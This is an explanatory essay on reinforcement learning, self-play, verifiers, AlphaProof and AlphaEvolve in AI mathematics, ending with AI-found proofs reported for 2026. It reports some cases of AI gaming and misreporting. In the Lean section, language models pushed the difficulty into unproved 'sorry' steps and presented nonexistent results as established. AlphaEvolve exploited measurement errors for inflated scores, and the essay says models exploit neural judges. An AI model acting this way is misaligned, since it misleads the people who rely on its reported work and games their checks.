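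In these experiments, imitating a stronger model, unlike trial and error, extended the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek had trained a small Qwen model on solutions that R1 wrote, and this model solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. This is nearly the reverse of what Silver and Sutton would predict, although R1 had itself learned by trial and error.

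### Why the hardest problems teach nothing

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) work out how often a question gives the model something to learn from. If the model solves it with probability *p*, a group of *G* answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*

If a model gives 16 answers to a problem it solves half the time, at least one is almost certain to be correct. The probability is 15% for a problem it solves 1% of the time, and 0.16% for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts. R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times on average, so it would almost never have learned directly from a problem that hard.

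Go doesn't have this difficulty because every self-play game has a winner, however badly both sides play. AlphaGo Zero could therefore learn from its first random games. A model that writes random text has almost no chance of producing a correct proof, so it has to start from the patterns it learned from human text. Yue and colleagues suspect that these patterns also limit what it explores, because most departures from them produce nonsense and earn no reward.

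Reasoning models' failure on some problems the base model could solve needs another explanation. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), analyses a simplified version of GRPO in which a model chooses among several right and several wrong ways to answer a question. With an accurate verifier, the model eventually stops using the wrong ways, but it also stops using every right way except the one that was most common at the start. If a model drops its rarer methods, it may lose the only one that works on some other problem.

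These arguments don't prove that training can never take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The network uses the same weights for every problem, so training on an easy problem may help it with a hard one that gave no training signal. This is roughly how AlphaGo Zero could learn to evaluate the end of a game first and the opening later. Experiments are needed to show how much of this transfer happens.

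### Is one success in thousands an ability?

Some critics think pass@k is the wrong measure because even blind guessing succeeds with enough attempts. Each AIME question has only a thousand possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would find the correct one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a base model that reached 100% within 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. They propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a certain share of its attempts. The table averages five types of mathematics problem that differed from those in training.

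| Model | Problems solved in at least 20% of attempts | Problems solved in at least 80% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| Trained with GRPO | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Trained with a variant that preserves more variety | 33.6% | 23.3% |

They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of such counts. At 256 attempts, more than 99% of the weight falls on success rates below 2%, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model can solve a problem at all and barely reflects how reliably it does so.

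Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) make a related objection. They argue that training promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. When they count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are right, they find that training does extend what a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues had already checked whether their base models were guessing. They read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. In one set of 25 school-level problems, 24 had at least one correct answer with sound working. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

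So the base models' rare successes were often real solutions. They amount to a usable ability only if someone can tell them apart from the failures. Researchers can check 256 different numerical answers against a benchmark's answer key, but someone asking a question outside a benchmark has no such key. A programmer with a good set of tests can find one correct program among thousands, and a system such as AlphaProof can find a correct proof by sending its attempts to a proof checker.

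### Training for longer and with a little help

Other critics accept the measure but think Yue and colleagues tested models with too little training. In 2025, in a project called ProRL, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. Some of these gains may come from learning an unfamiliar format, since puzzles of these kinds are rare in ordinary text.

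Whether a model seems unable to solve a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. Another trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, solved four AIME problems that its starting model had failed in 64 attempts. The website for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120, and gives a correct solution to each. On the same page, the researchers don't rule out that larger models and more data would change the result.

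Cai and colleagues tried to get past the missing signal directly. They repeated the following steps three times.

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows which problems it rarely or never solves.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. The model trains with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, including some that it could not solve before.

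Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the original models had failed in 256 attempts. They also failed some that the original models had solved, so the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350.

This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend a model's range. It is weaker evidence about trial and error alone, because the teacher gave each model 60 to 103 solutions. Cai and colleagues compare only the original model, ordinary reinforcement learning and the full method, so the share of the gain that came from the teacher is unknown.

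Some of the starting scores also look wrong. One of the five models, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on its own solutions, got 0% on the 2024 AIME in a single attempt, although DeepSeek had reported 86%. The test probably cut off the model's long answers or failed to read them. If so, some of the newly solved problems may only show that the models learned to finish before the cutoff.

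Their results for ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely around the average. It raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12% to 37%, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 74% to 55%. So training neither always extends a model's range nor always narrows it.

A few examples can also be enough without a teacher's reasoning. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to program in Q, a language for financial databases that is rare in public code. The original model solved none of the test problems, and ordinary GRPO raised that to 5%. The model could start learning partly because a program that passed some of the tests earned part of the reward.

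The researchers then put two working Q programs before half the questions at the start of training and gradually phased them out. The model trained this way solved 26.3% of the test problems without any examples. The same examples had hardly helped the untrained model, which solved 0.4% with them. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice, but practice worked much better once the examples had made early successes more common.

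The dispute continued through 2026. In November, *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) used pass@k to measure whether training had expanded what a model can do, but with only eight attempts per problem to save computation. Eight attempts are too few to establish this. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of solving it in eight attempts, so a rise in pass@8 may only mean that the model more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally.

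The limit that Yue and colleagues describe matters less to the ceiling argument than it seems to, because it is the base model's limit and not a human one. Their small base model solved about two thirds of a set of olympiad-style problems within 256 attempts, which most people could not do in any number of attempts. Training that only made these rare successes reliable could still produce a system that is better than most people, but it would not explain a result that the base model had almost no chance of producing. The models in these experiments were also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

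### Models that write their own problems

A fixed set of problems eventually stops being useful, because once a model solves all of them every time, there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. People then have to find harder problems. Self-play in Go keeps the opponent at the program's level, while in self-play for language models, the model writes its own problems.

Absolute Zero, a 2025 project by some of the same researchers as the pass@k study, uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short computer program and an input for it, and a Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The solver sees two of the program, input and output and has to work out the third, and the interpreter checks the result.

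The solver earns a reward for being right. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, but it is zero if the solver always fails. A puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75. This reward keeps the puzzles hard but solvable as the solver improves.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gained about 5 percentage points on programming tests and 15 on mathematics tests after training on puzzles that no person had written. These were single-attempt scores, so they do not settle the pass@k dispute. In December 2025, researchers at Meta applied the idea to real software. Their model practised by putting bugs into programs written by people and then fixing them, with tests to judge the fixes. It gained about 10 points on a standard bug-fixing benchmark.

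An interpreter can check what a program does, but most questions have no equivalent check. R-Zero, another project from 2025, did without one. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems, and a second copy answers each of them several times. The most common answer is treated as correct. The first copy gets the highest reward when about half of the second copy's answers match it.

A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 42.6% to 48.1% on mathematics tests in the first round, but gained only about one more point over the next two. As the problems got harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

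The same kind of vote made ChessFormer better than its teachers, and in both cases it fails when the most common answer is wrong. Once the model always gives its most common answer, more training on the vote can't improve it.

### Checking has to be easier than solving

A model can improve on its own output only if something can tell its good answers from its bad ones better than the model does when it writes them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. The gap is large for a sudoku, which is much quicker to check than to solve, but small for a forecast of next year's economy, because anyone who can tell which forecast is right could have made it.

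An imperfect verifier can still improve a model. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 240 right and 280 wrong. If the model learns to imitate the accepted answers, 46% of its next answers will be right. A second round raises this to 63%, and a third to 77%. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the model at 30%, and one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate makes it worse.

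Rad and colleagues derive the same rule for GRPO. What matters is

*J* = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

As long as *J* is positive, the model improves, and more mistakes by the checker only slow the improvement. If *J* is zero, the model stays the same, and if *J* is negative, its performance collapses. The researchers tested this by training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs while deliberately giving some of its programs the wrong reward. As predicted, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

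The test used random mistakes, but a checker that keeps making the same mistake is more dangerous. Suppose that 50 of the 700 wrong answers in the example share a flaw the checker never detects. It accepts all of these but only 80% of the right answers, so the flawed answers gain on the right ones in every round. The model's accuracy climbs to about 67% in the fourth round, then drops. After eight rounds, it gives as many flawed answers as right ones, and from then on it learns mostly from flawed answers.

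Rad and colleagues note that *J* can change during training and that AI judges tend to make systematic errors. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge R1-Zero's reasoning, because models learn to exploit such judges. For R1's general tasks, such as writing, it had no better option than a neural judge. It added rewards based on people's preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could teach the model to exploit the judge.

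### Training on unchecked output

A model that trains on its own output without any checker gradually loses what it knew. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in a collection of human text mentions a certain rare bird. A model learns this rate exactly and writes a thousand new sentences. The probability that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a second model that learns only from these sentences will never mention it, and neither will any model that learns only from the second one. Each generation loses more of the rare material in this way.

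In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues observed this loss, which they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, trained the next model on text from the first, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The experiment replaced most or all of the human text in each generation, which developers have no reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the damage stayed limited when they kept the human text and added the generated text to it. This prevents the collapse, but it doesn't by itself make a model better than its sources.

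Selecting from the text a model generates can make it useful for training. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model that became R1 write many solutions, then kept only some of them to train the next version.

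## AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve: search with an automatic check

An answer key can show that a model's final number is right, but not that its reasoning is sound. Google DeepMind has built two systems with stricter checks. AlphaProof, introduced in 2024, writes mathematical proofs in a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, writes programs that a computer runs and scores. Both use language models that learned from human text, but no person has to judge their attempts.

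### What Lean checks

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. This is a Lean proof that adding a natural number to itself gives an even number:

```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  exact ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that for every natural number *n* there is a *k* such that *n* + *n* = 2*k*. The second line uses *n* as this *k* and calls `omega`, a built-in procedure for arithmetic, to confirm that *n* + *n* = 2*n*. If the second line used *n* + 1 instead, Lean would reject the proof.

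Longer proofs consist of many such steps, called tactics. Lean keeps a list of goals, which are statements that still need a proof, and each tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with new ones. The proof is finished when the list is empty. An author can postpone a goal with the placeholder `sorry`, but a file that still contains `sorry` does not count as a proof.

Language models use this placeholder heavily. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) combined language models with Lean to attack open problems. They found that in failed attempts, the models had often moved the whole difficulty into one helper statement, which repeated the theorem in slightly different words, and marked it `sorry`. In other attempts, the models described a postponed statement as an established result from the literature when no such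 result existed, which a human reader might have believed.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For natural numbers, for example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the statement `a - b + b = a` is false when *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, even though it looks true.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran into a subtler case with a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and three colleagues. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number that needs only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) to a number that needs only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers. The share changes as one counts further, so "share" could mean the value it settles on or the lowest level it keeps returning to. The AI first found a proof for the first meaning. Lean accepted the proof but could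 not check whether the problem needed that meaning. The researchers decided that it needed the second and corrected the statement. The AI then solved that version too, and Lean accepted the new proof.

Errors can also come from the software around Lean. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) found that a popular tool for running Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they rechecked every proof as a separate file.

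### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof's training has five stages, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and DeepMind's November 2025 paper in *Nature*.

1. A language model learns from human text and from formal proofs that people wrote.
2. A second model, based on Google's Gemini, translates about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean. The result is about 80 million formal statements, as Nature Asia reports, so there must be many versions of each problem.
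3. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove these statements by searching through possible tactics.
4. When Lean confirms a proof, training makes its tactics more likely, and the improved model goes on to harder statements.
5. When a particular problem is too hard, AlphaProof generates variations of it and trains on those until it can solve the original.

A bad translation does little harm in training, because it is still a mathematical statement that the program can practice proving or disproving. A reasoning model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. The fifth stage gets around this difficulty by using easier variations of the problem, such as special cases, which the program may be able to solve.

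Kripner and Straka built a small open system, NanoProof, that closely follows AlphaProof's search. As in AlphaGo Zero, a network guides the search. Lean immediately runs each tactic the network suggests, and the search discards those that fail. A Go program has to commit to a move, but a proof search can return to any earlier goal and try something else.

If a tactic splits a goal into several, the program has to prove all of them. NanoProof's reward is therefore minus the number of tactics in the longest chain, which encourages the program to break problems into parts. Suppose induction splits a theorem into two cases, one needing one more tactic and the other needing three. The longest chain is the induction plus those three tactics, so the reward is −4. A proof with seven tactics in a single chain gets −7.

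The program also spends less time on theorems it proves every time and on theorems it has never proved. This keeps the practice at the right difficulty, as an equally strong opponent does in self-play.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. In 2024 DeepMind ran AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, on that year's six problems. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and a number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither program solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians graded the solutions by the contest's rules and gave all four full marks, for 28 points out of 42.

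That is the top of the silver range. The gold threshold was 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it, so the AI did better than the average contestant but not as well as the best. The programs also needed up to three days for some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Yet AlphaProof's three solutions included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved.

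Progress since then has been fast. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that each wrote Lean proofs solving all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a contest for university students.

### How much of AlphaProof's skill came from people

Silver and Sutton present AlphaProof as an early example of learning from experience. By their account, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years and then generated 100 million more, so people wrote about 0.1% of the total.

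The count understates what people contributed, because AlphaProof, like a reasoning model, had to learn from human material before trial and error could begin. NanoProof's training also began with human material, first 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and then 258,000 steps from human proofs. The generated proofs also depend on human work, since they can cite any theorem in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which now has more than 255,000 proofs. Google DeepMind acknowledges that AlphaProof would not have been possible without the people who built Lean and Mathlib.

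The best way to measure the value of the human proofs would be to train the same system without them, but Kripner and Straka did not have the computing power for proper comparisons of this kind. They did try adding another 64 million tokens of human-written Lean code from GitHub and saw no improvement, which is weak evidence that human data matters more for getting the system started than for improving it further.

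AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of the program that competed in 2024, shows that an AI can learn to solve problems in one area of mathematics, geometry, without human proofs. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained its language model from scratch on computer-generated problems. The computer draws random arrangements of points and lines, and a deduction engine applies the rules of geometry to derive facts about them. Each fact becomes a problem with a known proof. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) puts the number of these problems at 100 million.

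The engine does the routine reasoning, and the language model suggests what to add to a diagram when the engine is stuck. Suppose a triangle has two equal sides and the task is to prove that the angles opposite them are equal. Drawing a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner creates two triangles whose corresponding sides are equal, and the rest of the proof is routine.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 recent olympiad-level problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second version solved 84% of all Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the first, which puts it above the average gold medallist. Part of this gain came from the developers, who extended the system's formal language to cover 88% of the problems, up from 66%. AlphaGeometry2 solved about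 95% of the problems it could express.

So people supplied rules and a language, and the computer produced all the examples. This method depends on an engine that can derive interesting facts without guidance. Few other areas of mathematics have one, which is why AlphaProof could not use the method unchanged.

### A general language model overtakes the specialist

Tsoukalas and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Their main system combined Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, with Lean, AlphaProof and an evolutionary search. They ran it on 353 open problems posed by Erdős and others, and it solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. They then removed parts of the system and tried those nine problems again.

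| System | Problems solved (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean, without AlphaProof or evolutionary search | 9 |
| Smaller Gemini models and Lean | 0 |
| AlphaProof alone | 0 |

In the simple system in the first row, the model writes a draft, Lean returns its error messages, and the model revises. If the draft still has gaps at the end of a session, the model adds notes on what it has learned and starts the next session from there. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the simple one on two of the harder problems, but more expensive on most of the others.

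The comparison is biased against AlphaProof, because the researchers tested it only on the nine problems that a system built around Gemini had already solved. If AlphaProof alone could have solved some of the other 344, this test would not show it. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that human data holds a system back. With the same checker, a model trained on an enormous amount of human text solved problems that AlphaProof, a specialist trained mostly on its own proofs, did not. The result doesn't show that imitation alone is enough, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is a reasoning model that has presumably had plenty of reinforcement learning, and each of its proofs had to pass Lean's check.

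### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve looks for programs instead of proofs. The user has to provide an initial program, which may be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any solution (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop.

1. It picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. A language model reads them with their scores and proposes a change to the first one.
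3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database, where high-scoring programs are more likely to be picked again. The database also preserves some variety, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else.

The loop does not change the language models, so whatever AlphaEvolve achieves beyond their usual output comes from the search, the evaluator and any hints from the user.

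In its best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and for 56 years nobody had found a better one of the same general kind. AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation program and made 15 changes to reach the program that found the new method.

The loop builds up its result over many changes, which helps explain how it can get results that its language model would almost never produce in one attempt. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of proposing each of the 15 changes when it is needed. Finding them one after another would take about 1,500 attempts on average. The chance of writing all 15 in one attempt would be 0.01¹⁵, or one in 10³⁰.

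This works only if each change raises the score by itself, since the evaluator won't otherwise favour it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score that counts the touching cylinders doesn't improve when two cylinders move closer without touching. AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between them. Proofs have the same problem, because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper language model compare unfinished proofs, and converted the results into Elo ratings like those used in chess.

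### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the Fields medallist Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. Most involved finding an object that is as large, small or dense as possible. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases and matched it in 36, which leaves 8 where it did worse.

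For most of these problems, AlphaEvolve wrote search programs instead of writing the solution directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One compute-intensive call to a language model could then start a search through millions of candidates that used little compute.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
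| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | A simple or random start |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | A simple or random start |
| An inequality about how a function overlaps with itself (lower is better) | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | A tip about an optimisation method |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Code for a known construction |

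The last problem shows most clearly how the human and the machine contributions fit together. A difference basis for the numbers from 1 to *n* is a set of whole numbers whose differences include all of them. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a basis for 1 to 6:

- 1 = 1 − 0
- 2 = 6 − 4
- 3 = 4 − 1
- 4 = 4 − 0
- 5 = 6 − 1
- 6 = 6 − 0

Mathematicians look for small sets that cover every number up to a large *n*. To compare sets, they square the size of each set and divide by *n*, and a lower value is better. For a set of 4 numbers that covers everything up to 6, the value is 4²/6 = 2.67. The previous record was a set of 128 numbers that covers everything up to 6,166, which gives 128²/6,166 = 2.6571. The value provably can't go below about 2.434.

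AlphaEvolve could not beat the record by itself, so the researchers gave it code for generating Singer difference sets. A small example is {0, 1, 3} on a clock face with hours numbered 0 to 6, where the clockwise steps from one of these hours to another include every length from 1 to 6 exactly once. With this code, AlphaEvolve reached 2.6390, which closes about 8% of the gap between the old record and the theoretical limit. Mathematicians already knew this construction, which was the key idea, but had not got this far with it.

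### What the hints were worth

Sometimes AlphaEvolve improved after being told only what result was possible, without any hint about how to reach it. On a problem about small sets of points in finite grids, Georgiev and colleagues first gave it no help, and its sets stayed much larger than the best known. When they reran the experiment and told it only what size was possible, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known result.

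They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. It tended to make the most of the advice it received while keeping to the basic idea. Writing a good evaluator takes skill too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

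Without such care, AlphaEvolve exploits the evaluator. In one early experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked it for a function and measured its answers numerically. It kept finding extremely jagged functions whose impossibly high scores came from errors in the measurement. As with Lean, the check is automatic, but people have to make sure it checks the right thing.

The language model's knowledge also matters. On one of the easier problems, Georgiev and colleagues compared 50 runs with a cheap model to 20 runs with an expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but cost 15 to 30 times less per token, so it was cheaper overall. On the grid problem, however, it never found the most elaborate constructions. The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open version that can run on freely available models, and reports that it matched or beat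 AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### How new the results are

No person had found any of the 23 improvements before, but people could probably have found most of them. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have got any one of them with a few months of work, while his team needed a day or two and often knew little about the field. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They were judging one system in 2025, a year before AI proved some of the most famous open conjectures.

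AlphaEvolve has also helped mathematicians find something that nobody was looking for. In October 2025 a group used it to study the ways of reordering a set of items, such as a deck of cards. They wanted examples that scored high on a measure of complexity, and AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines that produced some. When the number of items was a power of two, the program shrank to about five lines. The mathematicians worked out what these lines did and recognised large, regular structures, cubes in many dimensions, that specialists had overlooked for 50 years.

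In one case, DeepMind's systems handled every step from discovery to checked proof. Georgiev and colleagues were looking for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in grids with a prime number of points along each side. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction slightly smaller than the best known one. Deep Think, a version of Gemini for long reasoning, proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof formalised the proof in Lean. AlphaEvolve found another construction in four dimensions, but Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof to formalise, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

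## The mathematical proofs of 2026

Between May and December 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The systems were language models, which are first trained to imitate human text. Generations of capable people had tried to settle these problems and failed, so the results clearly meet the fifth standard of superhuman performance.

| Date | Problem | Question | Answer |
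|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős unit distance problem | If *n* points lie in a plane, does the highest possible number of pairs exactly 1 apart grow only barely faster than *n*? | No |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | Can a fluid that starts out smooth reach infinite speed in a finite time, according to the standard equations of fluid flow? | Yes, if a smooth force acts on it |
| 6 October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Is there a fixed limit, short of the worst case, on how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread? | Yes |
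| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Are the prime numbers spread as evenly as they possibly could be? | Yes |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Is the permanent of a table of numbers fundamentally harder to compute than its determinant? | Yes |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | If a four-dimensional space matches the ordinary sphere continuously, does it also match it smoothly? | No |

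OpenAI's models found the first three results and the last. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that this was exactly six months after the unit distance result. Three days after Alpöge's proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The proofs show that permanents of larger tables, unlike determinants, can't be computed with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* covers the last result, for which OpenAI's model constructed spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly.

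### The unit distance proof

In 1946, Paul Erdős's best arrangement of points was a square grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains why the spacing matters. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, a point far from the edge has 12 others at a distance of exactly 1, because 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65, it has 16.

These neighbours come from prime factors. In the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* = √−1, the prime 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and 13 splits into (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a grid point √65 from the centre, for example (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*. There are four such products, and rotating them by quarter turns brings the total to 16. Each further prime that splits this way doubles the number.

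| Primes used | Neighbours at distance 1 | Points the grid needs, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 5, 13 | 16 | 65 |
| 5, 13, 17 | 32 | 1,105 |
| 5, 13, 17, 29 | 64 | 32,045 |

The grid must be wide enough to fit the circle of neighbours, so its size grows with the product of the primes. The number of neighbours only doubles from row to row, while the grid grows 13-fold, then 17-fold, then 29-fold. If the number of pairs is written as *n* to some power, that power therefore falls toward 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this happens for every arrangement.

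OpenAI's model found an arrangement for which the power stays above 1. It kept the primes fixed and changed the number system instead, using an infinite sequence of ever larger systems called number fields. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof, which runs roughly like this.

1. Pick a prime, such as 101, that splits into more and more factors as the systems grow. In a system of size *f*, it has *f* pairs of mirror-image factors.
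2. From each pair, take *k* factors in some mixture, for example all of one kind or half of each. That makes *k* + 1 choices per pair and (*k* + 1)^*f* combinations.
3. Many combinations don't correspond to an actual number, because unique factorisation can fail in these systems. But the combinations fall into *h* classes, so some class contains at least (*k* + 1)^*f* / *h* of them, and dividing one member of a class by another does give a number. Dividing that number by its own mirror image gives a step of length exactly 1.
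4. The numbers of the system form a grid in a space with many dimensions. Take the grid points within a fixed distance of the centre and project them onto a plane. Points that differ by one of the steps from stage 3 end up exactly 1 apart.

The number of points and the number of pairs now both grow exponentially with *f*. If there were 100^*f* points and 110^*f* pairs, the number of pairs would be the number of points to the power of about 1.02 for every *f*, since log 110 / log 100 ≈ 1.02.

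The construction would fail if *h* grew too fast or the grid became too sparse. A classical theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides an infinite tower of number fields in which neither happens. In the simplified version, the power exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin has shown that a power of 1.014 is possible. The best proven upper bound is 4/3.

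Most of the ingredients were old. Number theorists had built such towers with primes that split in the required way, and others had used grids from them to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. The sorting into classes resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues identify the move to ever larger number fields as a new ingredient. Sawin explains that people would have missed it because any single number field, however large, just gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the field could help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in fields of limited size and had thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that usually leads nowhere.

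The experts who wrote these commentaries disagreed on how original the proof was. Arul Shankar credits the model with ingenious ideas of its own. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent reading the model's, but she adds that they had no reason to look, since nearly everyone believed Erdős. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

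The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers suggests making the disagreement more precise by measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it, with surprising hints counting for more. For this proof, the list might begin with "look for a counterexample", followed by hints to generalise Erdős's grid and to try number fields of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's celebrated solution of a related problem, which required several unexpected ideas. He would still have recommended the paper for publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, without hesitation.

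If there was a limit on AI performance in May, it was already above what people had achieved, though perhaps not above what they could have achieved with a hint. Understanding AI reports that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, also disproved the conjecture after a mathematician gave it a small hint.

### Navier–Stokes and the October release

OpenAI's model had worked on the unit distance problem without any special setup. For the Navier–Stokes problem, the company used about 10,000 copies of a newer model at once. The copies ran for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars.

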